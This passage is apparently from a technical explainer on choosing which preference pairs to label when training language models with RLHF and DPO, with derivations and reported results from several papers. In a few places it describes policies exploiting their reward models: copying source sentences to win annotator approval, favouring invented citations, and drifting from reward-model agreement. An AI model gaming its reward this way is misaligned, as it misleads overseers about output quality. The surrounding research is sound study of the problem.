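With two features and $M$ starting as the identity matrix, a tied pair with $z=(2,0)$ scores 1, and a tied pair with $z=(0,1.8)$ scores 0.81. The designer picks the first pair. A copy of it would now score only 0.5, so the designer next picks the second pair, which still scores 0.81.

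The probability $p$ depends on the unknown weights, so developers use the current model's prediction in its place. Some designs drop the factor $p(1-p)$ and use $\sum zz^\top$ alone, which saves computation. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that such designs are not guaranteed to be optimal for preference labels.

### Applying the design to a neural network

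Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design to a neural reward model by treating the inputs to its final linear layer as $\phi$. They tested eight selection rules, including least confidence, widest gap and BatchBALD, on two datasets with features from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The best and most stable results came from two versions of D-optimal design, one based only on the new batch and one that also includes the information in earlier labels.

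Finding the batch with the largest determinant would also mean searching too many combinations. As a shortcut, Shen and colleagues start with the whole pool, calculate how fast the determinant would fall as each pair's weight is reduced, and keep the pairs for which it would fall fastest. The formula for the determinant shows that this method can select two near-duplicates, because their gradients are almost the same. Having many copies in the pool lowers the score of each one, but unlike the greedy procedure, the shortcut doesn't lower the scores of the remaining copies after choosing one.

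They also found that labels were more useful when annotators could compare responses to different prompts. Such pairs have more varied feature differences, and the Bradley–Terry model allows them. DPO cannot use these labels in the same way, because its $Z(x)$ term cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. People may also find it hard to judge whether a good poem is better than a good tax calculation.

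With 4,096 features and 1,000 labels, the determinant of $M$ is zero, because each pair supplies information in only one direction. Developers have to add a prior term to $M$, usually a multiple of the identity matrix, and the size of that term influences which pairs look valuable. With so few labels, the inverse of $M$ is also a poor estimate of the real uncertainty in the weights.

A more basic difficulty is that the features $\phi$ change with every round, because developers normally train the whole reward model. A matrix calculated from the old features then no longer describes what the model has learned. If the working program and the broken one from the earlier example have nearly the same features, $z$ is close to zero and D-optimal design gives the pair almost no value, even though its label might train the lower layers to distinguish the two programs.

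DPO has no separate reward layer to supply the features, so one way to adapt the formula is to replace $z$ with the gradient of the implicit reward gap with respect to the policy's weights. For small changes in the weights, this gradient acts as a feature difference. Zhao and Jun credit Kveton and colleagues (2025) and Muldrew and colleagues with developing active learning specifically for DPO. *ActiveDPO* (2025) bases its selection rule on the language model itself and allows the reward to be non-linear. Its guarantee relies on neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks whose gradients hardly change during training. The guarantee also assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no response can win more than 88% of the time. In its experiments, the rule outperformed the alternatives mainly in the last few rounds.

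### Spreading the batch over prompts

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, keep the ordinary BALD score and add a reward for variety. Their method, BAL-PM, selects the pair that maximises

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)+\lambda\,\hat H(X\cup\{x\}),$$

where $U$ is the mutual information from a committee of small networks on a frozen language model, $X$ is the set of prompts already chosen, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The second term estimates how widely the prompts are spread in the language model's feature space. It is larger for a prompt that lies in a sparse part of the pool and has few selected prompts near it. After each choice, the algorithm updates only the count of selected neighbours and leaves $U$ unchanged until the next retraining. This makes large batches cheap to choose, with none of BatchBALD's joint entropies.

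Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving had used. Plain BALD again did no better than random selection. About 30% of the prompts in its batches were repeats, whereas nearly all of BAL-PM's batches contained only distinct prompts. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which were absent from the training data. The reduction on Reddit stayed between 31% and 33% when Melo and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters.

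Part of this saving may depend on the dataset, which has only about 14,000 prompts with an average of six or seven pairs each, so even random selection often repeats prompts. A developer who generates one pair for each new prompt would not have this repetition. Melo and colleagues found that both terms in their score contributed, so variety alone does not explain the result. They measured only how well the preference model predicted labels and did not train a policy with it.

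The variety term depends only on the prompts. One pair of responses might differ mainly in accuracy and another pair for the same prompt mainly in tone, but the score treats the second pair as a partial repeat. Melo and colleagues also warn that nonsensical prompts could score highly if the language model places them far apart in its feature space.

### Choosing prompts with a guarantee

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. A version of their example has 10,000 prompts with two responses each. The feature difference is $(1,0)$ for 9,999 of the prompts and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ for the remaining one. Under the true weights, the first response is better by the same large margin for every prompt. A developer who labels 100 random prompts will almost certainly miss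 the odd one. The labels then give evidence about only the first feature, so the fitted reward model puts all its weight on that feature and scores the wrong response higher for the odd prompt. Das and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 98%.

Their alternative, APO, assumes that the reward is linear in fixed, known features. At each step it searches all prompts and responses for the pair whose reward gap has the widest confidence interval. In the example, it would pick the odd prompt almost at once, because the earlier labels contain no information about the second feature. They prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of labels.

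Both theorems measure the shortfall on the worst prompt. If a developer cares about average quality, an error on one prompt in 10,000 hardly matters, and random selection does well in the same example. The $1/\sqrt T$ bound is also too loose to predict a label budget. Ignoring logarithms and other constants, it is proportional to $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. For gaps of up to 3, $\kappa$ is about 22, and with 4,096 features the expression stays above 1 until $T$ reaches roughly 370 million. Real experiments show differences between selection rules after a few hundred labels, so the bound cannot explain them.

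The practical version of APO also departs from the theory by dropping the factor $p(1-p)$ and filling each batch with the pairs that have the widest intervals. It doesn't update the intervals while filling a batch, so the batch can again contain near-duplicates. It still did well in two tests on film reviews, which used a small language model and had a sentiment classifier as the oracle. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 available pairs, selected with APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% of the pairs, selected the same way, won 60% of comparisons with a policy trained on the random 40%.

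The second test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and also gave a 60% win rate, with equal numbers of labels. Das and colleagues built the training pool so that more than half the pairs were close and only an eighth had wide gaps. They say random selection is more likely to do harm in such a pool, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary pools.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose the prompt for which the value of the best response is most uncertain. In their theoretical version, the oracle compares the most promising response with one drawn at random from all possible responses. They prove a similar $1/\sqrt T$ bound, assuming that the reward and the chance of beating a random response are both smooth functions of the prompt and response. Comparing against a random response isn't useful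 for a language model, since nearly every random string of tokens is gibberish and loses. The version they tested, which the theorem does not cover, selects batches by the uncertainty of a policy trained with DPO. They report improvements of up to about 13% over other methods when labels are scarce.

### Choosing who supplies the label

Batch selection can also include choosing which annotator labels each pair. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extends D-optimal design to choose conversations and annotators together. The reliability parameter $\rho_j$ introduced earlier multiplies the reward gap for annotator $j$, so one label from that annotator contributes $\rho_j^2\,p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to the Fisher information, where $p=\sigma(\rho_j\theta^\top z)$.

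On a pair with a gap of 0.1, an annotator with reliability 2 provides about four times as much information as one with reliability 1. On a pair with a gap of 3, the more reliable annotator provides less than a quarter as much, because their verdict is almost certain in advance, while the less reliable annotator's occasional errors help to show how large the gap is. A D-optimal plan would therefore send close pairs to experts and clear ones to cheaper annotators. The plan depends on accurate estimates of reliability. It also assumes that annotators make mistakes mainly on close pairs, which isn't true of someone who has misunderstood the task.

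*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) collects annotator labels only for pairs where the policy is unsure, and trains on the policy's own predicted preferences for the rest. A fixed labelling budget therefore covers more pairs, but if the policy is confident and wrong about a pair, its mistake enters the training data.

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, try to catch those mistakes. Their method, CoAct, is for questions with a definite final answer, such as mathematics problems. Each round works like this:

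1. The policy writes eight responses to each question. The method provisionally prefers a response with the most common final answer to one with the least common.
2. Some of the 300 oracle labels go to questions on which the policy's answers agree least.
3. The others go to questions on which the answers agree well but whose features are far from those of questions the oracle has already confirmed as correct.
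4. The policy labels the remaining high-agreement questions itself and writes new questions modelled on confirmed ones.
5. DPO training, with an added term that raises the probability of preferred responses, uses both kinds of label.

In the fourth round with Llama 3 8B, 83% to 87% of the self-labels that the distance test in step 3 picked out were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when Xu and colleagues instead picked the self-labels with the lowest agreement from the same high-agreement group.

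Four rounds of CoAct raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 39.4% for the best competing selection rule and 34.6% for random selection. Xu and colleagues report a final lead of 4 to 8 points over the strongest competitor, but their results for two models and three benchmarks show leads of 0.3 to 4.8 points. On competition mathematics, Llama 3 8B did worse with CoAct than with random selection for the first two rounds, probably because the model's own labels were too poor to learn from.

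The free labels seem to account for the gain. When Xu and colleagues removed the self-labels and the new questions, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell to 36.4%, lower than three of the four competing results, which also used only oracle labels. The oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, although they describe the method as collaboration between humans and AI. GPT-5 without the answers did about as well.

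Xu and colleagues also prove that adding self-labels to correct oracle labels shrinks the policy's shortfall by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_{\text{self}}}{N_{\text{oracle}}}(1-2\varepsilon)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of self-labels that are wrong. With 300 oracle labels and 3,000 self-labels, of which 20% are wrong, the factor is 2.1. The proof assumes that every self-label has the same chance of being wrong. But when most of a model's eight responses agree on a false answer, the cause is usually a mistake it repeats on similar questions, and the success of the distance test suggests that such mistakes do cluster.

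## Using each label at once in a policy update

The batch methods described so far separate labelling from training. An *immediate update* uses new labels to change the policy before it generates its next responses. Developers can combine immediate updates with an acquisition function, but the two can conflict because a policy gradient depends on how often each pair appears as well as on which response wins.

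### Retraining on a store and updating at once

APL follows the full active learning cycle and resets the model to its starting weights before each round of training. On the film review task, each round picks 128 response pairs from a pool of 4,000, and DPO training makes 50 passes through all the labels collected so far. On Reddit summaries, the pool has 2,048 pairs and training makes 70 passes. Muldrew and colleagues chose these numbers by checking how long training took to converge on validation data.

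This method uses each label many times. With 64 pairs per gradient step, a budget of 768 review labels takes six rounds and 2,100 steps, and each first-round label is used 300 times. Only the last 600 steps train the final policy. The other 1,500 matter because they trained the intermediate policies that generated and scored the later pairs.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, use each label once. A language model acts as the oracle, and one training step works like this:

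1. Draw a batch of prompts at random and have the current policy write two responses to each.
2. Ask the oracle which response in each pair is better.
3. Take one gradient step on a preference loss such as DPO's.
4. Discard the pairs and start again with the updated policy.

In most of their experiments, Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, as the policy and the much larger PaLM 2-L as the oracle. The oracle compared each pair in both orders, and they averaged the two scores so that neither response gained an advantage from coming first. Their batches contained 128 pairs, as APL's do, so the two procedures collect the same number of labels at a time but use them differently.

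| | APL | Online AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled | The 128 highest-scoring of 2,048 or 4,000 | Every pair the policy writes |
| Use of each label | 50 or 70 passes in its own round and every later one | One gradient step |
| What carries over | The labels, but not the trained weights | The trained weights, but not the labels |
| What training optimises | DPO loss on all stored labels, to convergence | DPO loss on the newest pairs, one step at a time |

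Guo and colleagues used each label once and found that a visible change in behaviour needed about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 labelled pairs, which they consider far too many for one user to supply. At the prices quoted earlier for labelling TikTok comments, a quicker task than comparing responses, the labels would cost about $256 with GPT-5.2 and $21,000 with human annotators. APL suits budgets where labels cost more than retraining, while online AI feedback suits those where a label costs little more than the computation that uses it.

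Keeping the labels also protects against bad training runs, since a policy that overfits in one round starts over in the next. But stored labels can become outdated. If a developer decides that answers should be shorter, the old labels still favour the old length, whereas an online oracle can apply a new instruction to the next batch. Guo and colleagues tested such instructions by training a separate policy with each one. Responses averaged about 120 tokens when the oracle judged only helpfulness, 90 when it also favoured short answers and 40 when it favoured very short ones. The shorter answers were less helpful, though still better than the starting model's.

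### How pairs are chosen and when labels are used

APL and online AI feedback differ in both how they choose pairs and when they use the labels, so comparing one with the other cannot show which difference matters. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested immediate updates both with and without an acquisition function. Their work and APL's experiments together fill all four combinations:

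| | Store the labels and retrain | Update the policy at once |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | APL's random baseline; offline and periodic training in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Online AI feedback; online training in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* |
| Pairs chosen by an acquisition function | APL | APL's one-step variant; information-directed exploration in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* |

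The usual terms do not separate these choices well. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, call a method online if the policy gathers examples by interacting with its environment and learns from them. An online method is also on-policy if the policy that writes the responses is the one being trained. Neither term describes which responses get a label. APL collects its newest pairs from the current policy, but most of its training data in later rounds come from earlier versions of the policy.

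Some online methods filter their data without reducing the number of labels needed. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) has the policy write several responses to each prompt, has the oracle score them all, and trains only on the best. Muldrew and colleagues point out that the oracle has already judged every response by the time RAFT discards any. Filtering after scoring may improve the training data, but an acquisition function reduces the number of labels needed only if it selects responses before the oracle scores them.

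### The raw label as a policy gradient

The simplest immediate update feeds the label straight into a policy gradient. Suppose the policy writes a response $y$ to a prompt, and a frozen copy of the policy, $\bar\pi$, writes a rival response $y'$. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the policy's win rate against the copy is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\bar\pi}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

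The copy has to stay frozen because a policy compared with itself always wins half the time, however good or bad its responses are. The gradient of the win rate is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[P(y\succ y')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\big(P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Subtracting one half does not change the average update. It only adds a constant multiple of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which averages to zero over the policy's own responses because their probabilities add up to one. The subtraction is still useful because it makes the signal positive for a likely winner and negative for a likely loser.

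The developer does not know $P$, but a label is a random draw with that probability. Let $L$ be 1 if the oracle prefers $y$ and 0 if it prefers $y'$. At the moment of sampling, the copy and the policy are identical, so one label can update both responses:

$$g=\tfrac12\big(L-\tfrac12\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y')\big].$$

The average of $g$ over the policy's own pairs is exactly $\nabla_\theta J$. This is a version of REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm.

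As an example, suppose the policy has three possible responses, each with probability one third and each with its own logit, the number that determines its probability. The oracle has no preference between $a$ and $b$, and prefers either of them to $c$ with probability 0.9. For a pair of distinct responses, the square bracket is $+1$ for the logit of $y$, $-1$ for the logit of $y'$ and zero for the third. The average update for each pair is then easy to calculate:

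| Pair drawn | Chance | Logit of $a$ | Logit of $b$ | Logit of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 2/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 2/9 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 2/9 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| The same response twice | 3/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all draws | | +0.044 | +0.044 | −0.089 |

On average, the policy moves towards $a$ and $b$ equally and away from $c$, which matches the oracle's preferences. Single updates are much noisier. One in ten comparisons between $a$ and $c$ pushes the policy the wrong way, as strongly as each of the other nine pushes it the right way.

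*SP3O* (2026) describes a related method in which the oracle compares segments of an agent's behaviour. The method uses these preferences to estimate how much more reward one segment earned than the other, then calculates a policy gradient without training a reward model. It can use a label for several updates because it keeps a reference policy fixed for a while and corrects for the growing difference between that policy and the one in training. It makes this correction with importance sampling, which weights each item by how likely it is under the policy in training relative to the reference policy.

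### The DPO loss on fresh pairs

Online AI feedback uses the DPO loss or one of two similar losses, IPO and SLiC. For one labelled pair, a DPO step moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,(L-\hat p)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y')\big],\qquad \hat p=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')\big).$$

This is the DPO gradient from the discussion of APL, rewritten to cover both verdicts. Apart from a constant factor, it differs from the REINFORCE update only in using the policy's own prediction $\hat p$ where REINFORCE uses one half. Before training, $\hat p$ is one half for every pair, so the two methods' first steps differ only in size.

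The DPO and REINFORCE updates diverge as the policy learns. If $a$ beats $c$ in 90% of labels, the average DPO update for that pair is zero once the policy predicts that $a$ will win with probability 0.9. REINFORCE keeps pushing $a$ up and $c$ down just as strongly whenever the pair comes up, so it needs a separate penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. DPO also corrects accidental drift. If $a$ and $b$ are tied but chance labels have raised $a$, the policy predicts that $a$ will win more than half the time, and the average DPO update moves the prediction back towards a tie. The average REINFORCE update for a tied pair is always zero, so it does not reverse the drift.

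The DPO update on fresh pairs is not strictly a policy gradient. The weights $\theta$ affect both the loss on each pair and which pairs the policy generates, and a full derivative of the average loss would include both effects. Guo and colleagues omit the second by treating the sampled responses and their labels as fixed data. RLHF, by contrast, typically uses policy gradient methods that give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of its objective. Including the missing term in the DPO update would not necessarily help, because a policy can lower its average loss by generating pairs whose winner is easy to predict, without generating better responses.

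He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Advantage Regression* that DPO and similar losses are off-policy methods that nobody has properly adapted to online learning. They also object that binary labels discard information, because a language model used as the labeller can rate each response as well as pick the better of two. In their method, the labeller scores several responses from the current policy, and the policy then trains on all of them. Responses that score above the average get exponentially more weight, and those the policy already favours much more than the starting model did get less.

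With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this method had a win rate of 98% on Reddit summaries, compared with 78% for online DPO. Its lead was much smaller on two dialogue tasks, at 93% to 90% for helpfulness and 86% to 84% for harmlessness. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of several responses also reached 98% on the summaries, so the large gain there did not require the new weighting formula. Scoring several responses per prompt may account for much of that gain.

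### A label that updates a reward model first

Asghari and colleagues use labels to train a reward model, which they then use to update the policy. Several of them also worked on the earlier *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, which used labels to improve a reward model but kept the language model fixed. The newer system updates both models after every batch of 64 labels. The policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the reward model starts from the same network with a new output layer.

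If the oracle chooses $Y$ over $Y'$ for prompt $X$, the reward model with weights $\phi$ first takes a step in the direction

$$\Delta\phi=\nabla_\phi\ln p_\phi(Y\succeq Y'\mid X),$$

where $p_\phi$ is its Bradley–Terry probability. This is the same cross-entropy training as in ordinary RLHF, one batch at a time. The updated reward model then supplies the signal for the policy:

$$\Delta\theta=\Big(p_\phi(Y\succeq Y'\mid X)-\tfrac12+\varepsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(Y\mid X)-\beta\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid X,Y_{<\ell})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid X,Y_{<\ell})\big).$$

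In this formula, $Y$ is whichever response in the pair the oracle chose. Without $\varepsilon$, the first term is the REINFORCE signal with a predicted probability in place of the label. When the true probability is 0.9, a raw label gives a signal of $+0.5$ nine times in ten and $-0.5$ otherwise, while an accurate reward model gives $+0.4$ every time. The model also combines evidence from earlier labels on similar responses. If it is inaccurate, its errors affect the policy updates just as consistently.

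The second term sums the divergence between the policy and an *anchor* over every token of the response. The anchor's weights $\bar\theta$ are a moving average of the policy's recent weights. Because the anchor follows the policy with a lag, unlike the fixed starting model in DPO, the term limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can eventually move.

The small positive number $\varepsilon$ is the *affirmative nudge*. Asghari and colleagues found that online training without it improved the policy for a while and then made it much worse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate prevented this but gave a weaker policy. With the nudge, the policy kept improving at the original learning rate. If $p_\phi$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is, say, 0.05, the signal for the likely winner rises from 0.4 to 0.45, and that for the likely loser from −0.4 to −0.35.

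Asghari and colleagues support the nudge with training curves but do not derive it, and why it works is not obvious. In an exact policy gradient it would have no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting one half has none. But the system samples each token from only the five most likely at that position, so raising the probability of everything it samples shifts probability towards those tokens and away from the rest of the vocabulary. This may counteract the negative signals, which lower the probability of a poor response without specifying which responses should become more likely.

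The reward model can also score pairs that the oracle has never seen. The policy writes 16 responses to each of the 64 prompts, and the oracle compares two of them. In the version without an acquisition function, the policy update then uses the following pairs:

1. For each labelled prompt, it uses the pair that the oracle compared and the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.
2. For each of 64 new prompts without any labels, it uses the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest.

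Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so a batch of 64 labels gives 128 policy gradients. Another 384 come from pairs picked by predicted reward, which need no extra labels, for a total of 512.

Guo and colleagues considered updating a reward model during training but thought it would greatly complicate the procedure. But an online DPO policy they trained on a fixed reward model's verdicts won less than 30% of comparisons with a policy trained on the language model's own verdicts. They attribute the weakness of fixed reward models to the policy's responses becoming less like those in the reward model's training data. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without any reward model. Their best version was somewhat better than offline training but not competitive with their full system, whose results a later section covers.

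### How selection changes a policy gradient

The average of the REINFORCE update equals the gradient of the win rate only if the pairs come from the policy itself. An acquisition function changes how often each pair appears. Let $s(y,y')$ be the chance that a pair gets a label once the policy has written it. The average update is then proportional to

$$\mathbb E\big[s(y,y')\,g\big]\quad\text{instead of}\quad\mathbb E[g].$$

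These generally point in different directions. In the three-response example, an accurate least-confidence rule would label only the tied pair, $a$ and $b$. Each label raises one of their logits by 0.25 and lowers the other by the same amount, so the average update is zero. The policy learns nothing about $c$, the one response it should avoid.

The noise on the tied pair also accumulates. With a step size of 0.1, each label raises or lowers the difference between the two logits by 0.05. After 400 labels, the difference is typically about 1 in size, which makes one response 2.7 times as probable as the other even though the pair is tied.

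Survey statisticians correct for unequal sampling by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, and the same correction works here if every pair has some chance of getting a label:

$$\mathbb E\Big[s(y,y')\cdot\frac{g}{s(y,y')}\Big]=\mathbb E[g].$$

If a rule never labels a pair, $s$ is zero for that pair and no weight can restore its contribution. Most acquisition functions rank a pool and take the top of the list, so pairs below the cutoff have no chance of being labelled. APL leaves out about 97% of its review pool each round.

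A randomised rule could give every pair at least a small chance of being labelled, but it would make the updates noisier. If the developer always labels the tie, labels the other two pairs only one time in ten, and multiplies their updates by ten, the average update is correct again. However, for the same number of labels, the estimated update for $c$ has more than five times the variance it has when the developer labels every pair of distinct responses.

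Selection can save labels without distorting the gradient. A rule that skipped the tie and labelled only the pairs containing $c$ would use a third fewer labels and avoid the noise from labelling ties. The average update would stay the same, because ties contribute nothing to it. This is a reason to prefer pairs with wide gaps to near-ties, provided the developer can predict the gaps. But labelling only the pair with the widest gap can distort the update. If $b$ were very slightly worse than $a$, this rule would raise the logit of $a$, lower that of $c$ and leave that of $b$ unchanged, although $b$ should get almost the same increase as $a$.

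Training to convergence on stored labels is less sensitive to how often each pair appears. Suppose the developer labels $a$ against $b$ and $a$ against $c$ many times, but never $b$ against $c$. If DPO fits an implicit reward gap of 0 between $a$ and $b$, and a gap of 2.2 between $a$ and $c$ (a 0.9 probability that $a$ is preferred), then $b$ is also 2.2 above $c$ and gains as much as $a$. It makes little difference whether 10% or 90% of the labels compare $a$ with $b$, as long as both pairs have enough labels.

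With the same two pairs, REINFORCE raises $a$ at the expense of $c$ and never raises $b$. Immediate DPO updates fall in between. The first steps raise only $a$, but once $a$ is above $b$, further labels on the tied pair reduce the gap between them.

The difference arises because DPO and reward models learn a preference probability for each pair. Selecting pairs affects how precisely they learn this probability, but not its correct value. A policy gradient is an average over pairs, so selecting pairs changes its value. The advantage is only partial, because a real network cannot fit every preference exactly and fits the most frequent pairs more closely. If every stored label is on the tie, retraining teaches the policy nothing about $c$ either, because no label covers it.

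This is a strong argument for putting a reward model between selection and the policy. In their information-directed version, Asghari and colleagues send the oracle the pair on which a committee of 100 reward heads disagrees most, as in infomax. Those labels train the reward model, and the policy can learn from other pairs too. Pairs of responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards are also a selected sample, so the policy update is still not an exact gradient of the win rate. But in the three-response example, an accurate reward model would pair $a$ or $b$ with $c$, which gives the update the right direction.

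Selecting prompts creates a similar bias, since a policy gradient also averages over prompts. Labelling only difficult mathematics questions, for example, trains the policy for a different mix of prompts from the one users send. Asghari and colleagues avoid this bias by taking prompts in random order and selecting only among the responses to each prompt. APL ranks pairs across the whole pool, so it can leave out some kinds of prompt entirely.

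### APL with a single gradient step

Muldrew and colleagues also tried their widest-gap rule with immediate updates. The policy keeps its weights from one round to the next and takes a single gradient step on the latest 128 labels. They did this to save computation, since a budget of 768 labels then requires six steps instead of 2,100.

Muldrew and colleagues repeated the film review experiment with three random seeds, and the widest-gap rule gave significantly higher win rates than random selection. They call the result preliminary, and there is no equivalent result for Reddit summaries. It shows that selection can help when the policy uses each label at once. Both versions used immediate updates, so the comparison does not show whether immediate updates are better than retraining.

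Without a reset, the policy still has its confident mistakes when the labels arrive, so the result fits the argument that wide gaps produce large corrections. But gradient size is probably not the whole explanation. The main experiments used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. If the variant also used Adam, larger gradients would not automatically have produced larger steps, and the advantage would have come mainly from the direction of the update.

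Selection bias may also have done less harm on this task than it usually would. The oracle's main criterion was how positive a review sounded, so a model would probably learn the same preference from the pairs with the widest gaps as from the rest of the pool. A general assistant has to balance accuracy, tone, safety and length, and the widest gaps between its responses might reflect only one or two of these.

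## Offline, periodic and online collection compared

Even a developer who chooses pairs at random has to decide which version of the policy writes the responses and when the oracle labels them. In *offline collection*, a fixed model writes every response, and the oracle labels the pairs before training begins. In *periodic collection*, the oracle labels pairs in a few large rounds, each with responses from a newer policy. In *online collection*, the oracle labels the current policy's responses throughout training.

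Training can use new responses without new labels. In ordinary RLHF, the policy keeps generating new responses, but a reward model trained on old labels scores them. In offline DPO, both the responses and the labels are old. Two experiments that each compare "online" with "offline" training may therefore test different things.

### How a policy outruns its labels

A fixed dataset covers the responses the starting model tends to write. As training changes the policy, it writes more responses of kinds that are rare or absent in the dataset, and the reward model has to score them with few or no relevant labels.

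Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses cites an invented source. A dataset of 5,000 pairs will contain about one such response, too few for the reward model to learn that the oracle dislikes them. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores these responses one point above all others, which it scores equally. According to the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of an invented source by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so 69% of the new policy's responses cite an invented source. If the oracle then labels 100 pairs from the new policy, about 43 will compare a faulty response with a sound one, which should be enough to correct the reward model.

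A policy trained with DPO can also shift probability to responses outside the labelled pair, because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two labelled responses change relative to each other. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 0.4 for each labelled response and 0.2 for all others combined. Training could lower the preferred response to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.02. The loss falls because the preferred response is now ten times as probable as the rejected one, but the other responses now have a combined probability of 0.78, and the label gives no evidence about their quality. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes this as the main weakness of offline preference training: the dataset may not contain the failures that appear when the policy writes its own responses.

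Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how a policy exploits its reward model. They split their labels in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. Both halves came from the same pool of responses, so the test could not detect errors that the two reward models shared.

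The mismatch can also exist before training starts, if a different model wrote the dataset's responses. Guo and colleagues note that developers can reduce this initial gap by fine-tuning the policy to imitate those responses, but the policy still moves away from them later.

### Fresh labels for the reward model

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* compared offline and online label collection using the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model learned to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Annotators picked the best of four responses. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the labelled responses. In the online version, annotators kept labelling responses from the policy as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. In both versions,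 the policy trained on reward scores for its own new responses, so the main difference was when the labels were collected.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive style | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive style | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Each result covers 1,024 prompts, with three annotators voting on each. The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for Reddit summaries. The researchers suggest that fresh labels made no difference on the style tasks because those tasks need very little data. The advantage of fresh labels on summaries is less certain than it looks, because chance differences between training runs may be nearly as large. On Reddit posts, an online policy with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

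The online summarisers also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators still preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, perhaps because copied text is a quick sign that a summary is accurate. Fresh labels bring the reward model closer to the oracle's preferences, including any that result from shortcuts in its judgements.

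Bai and colleagues collected labels in rounds. Their first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used responses from an initial model with 52 billion parameters. Another 52,000 used rejection sampling, in which an early reward model picks the best of several responses, usually 16. The last 22,000 used responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers replaced these policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. For each round, they added the new labels to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so several versions of the policy wrote responses at the same time. Annotators wrote their own messages to the models, so the prompts also changed with the policy.

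Annotators clearly preferred the final policy to one trained without the weekly rounds, but the final policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for this, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings, one on the 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and the other on about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Annotators again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This shows that labels on better models' responses can be more useful, but not how much the weekly updates contributed, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. The researchers also think their annotators probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of which model wrote the responses.

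Better policies also produce harder comparisons. The final reward model predicted 74% of annotators' choices on the initial model's responses, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on those from the weekly rounds.

### Fresh responses for the policy

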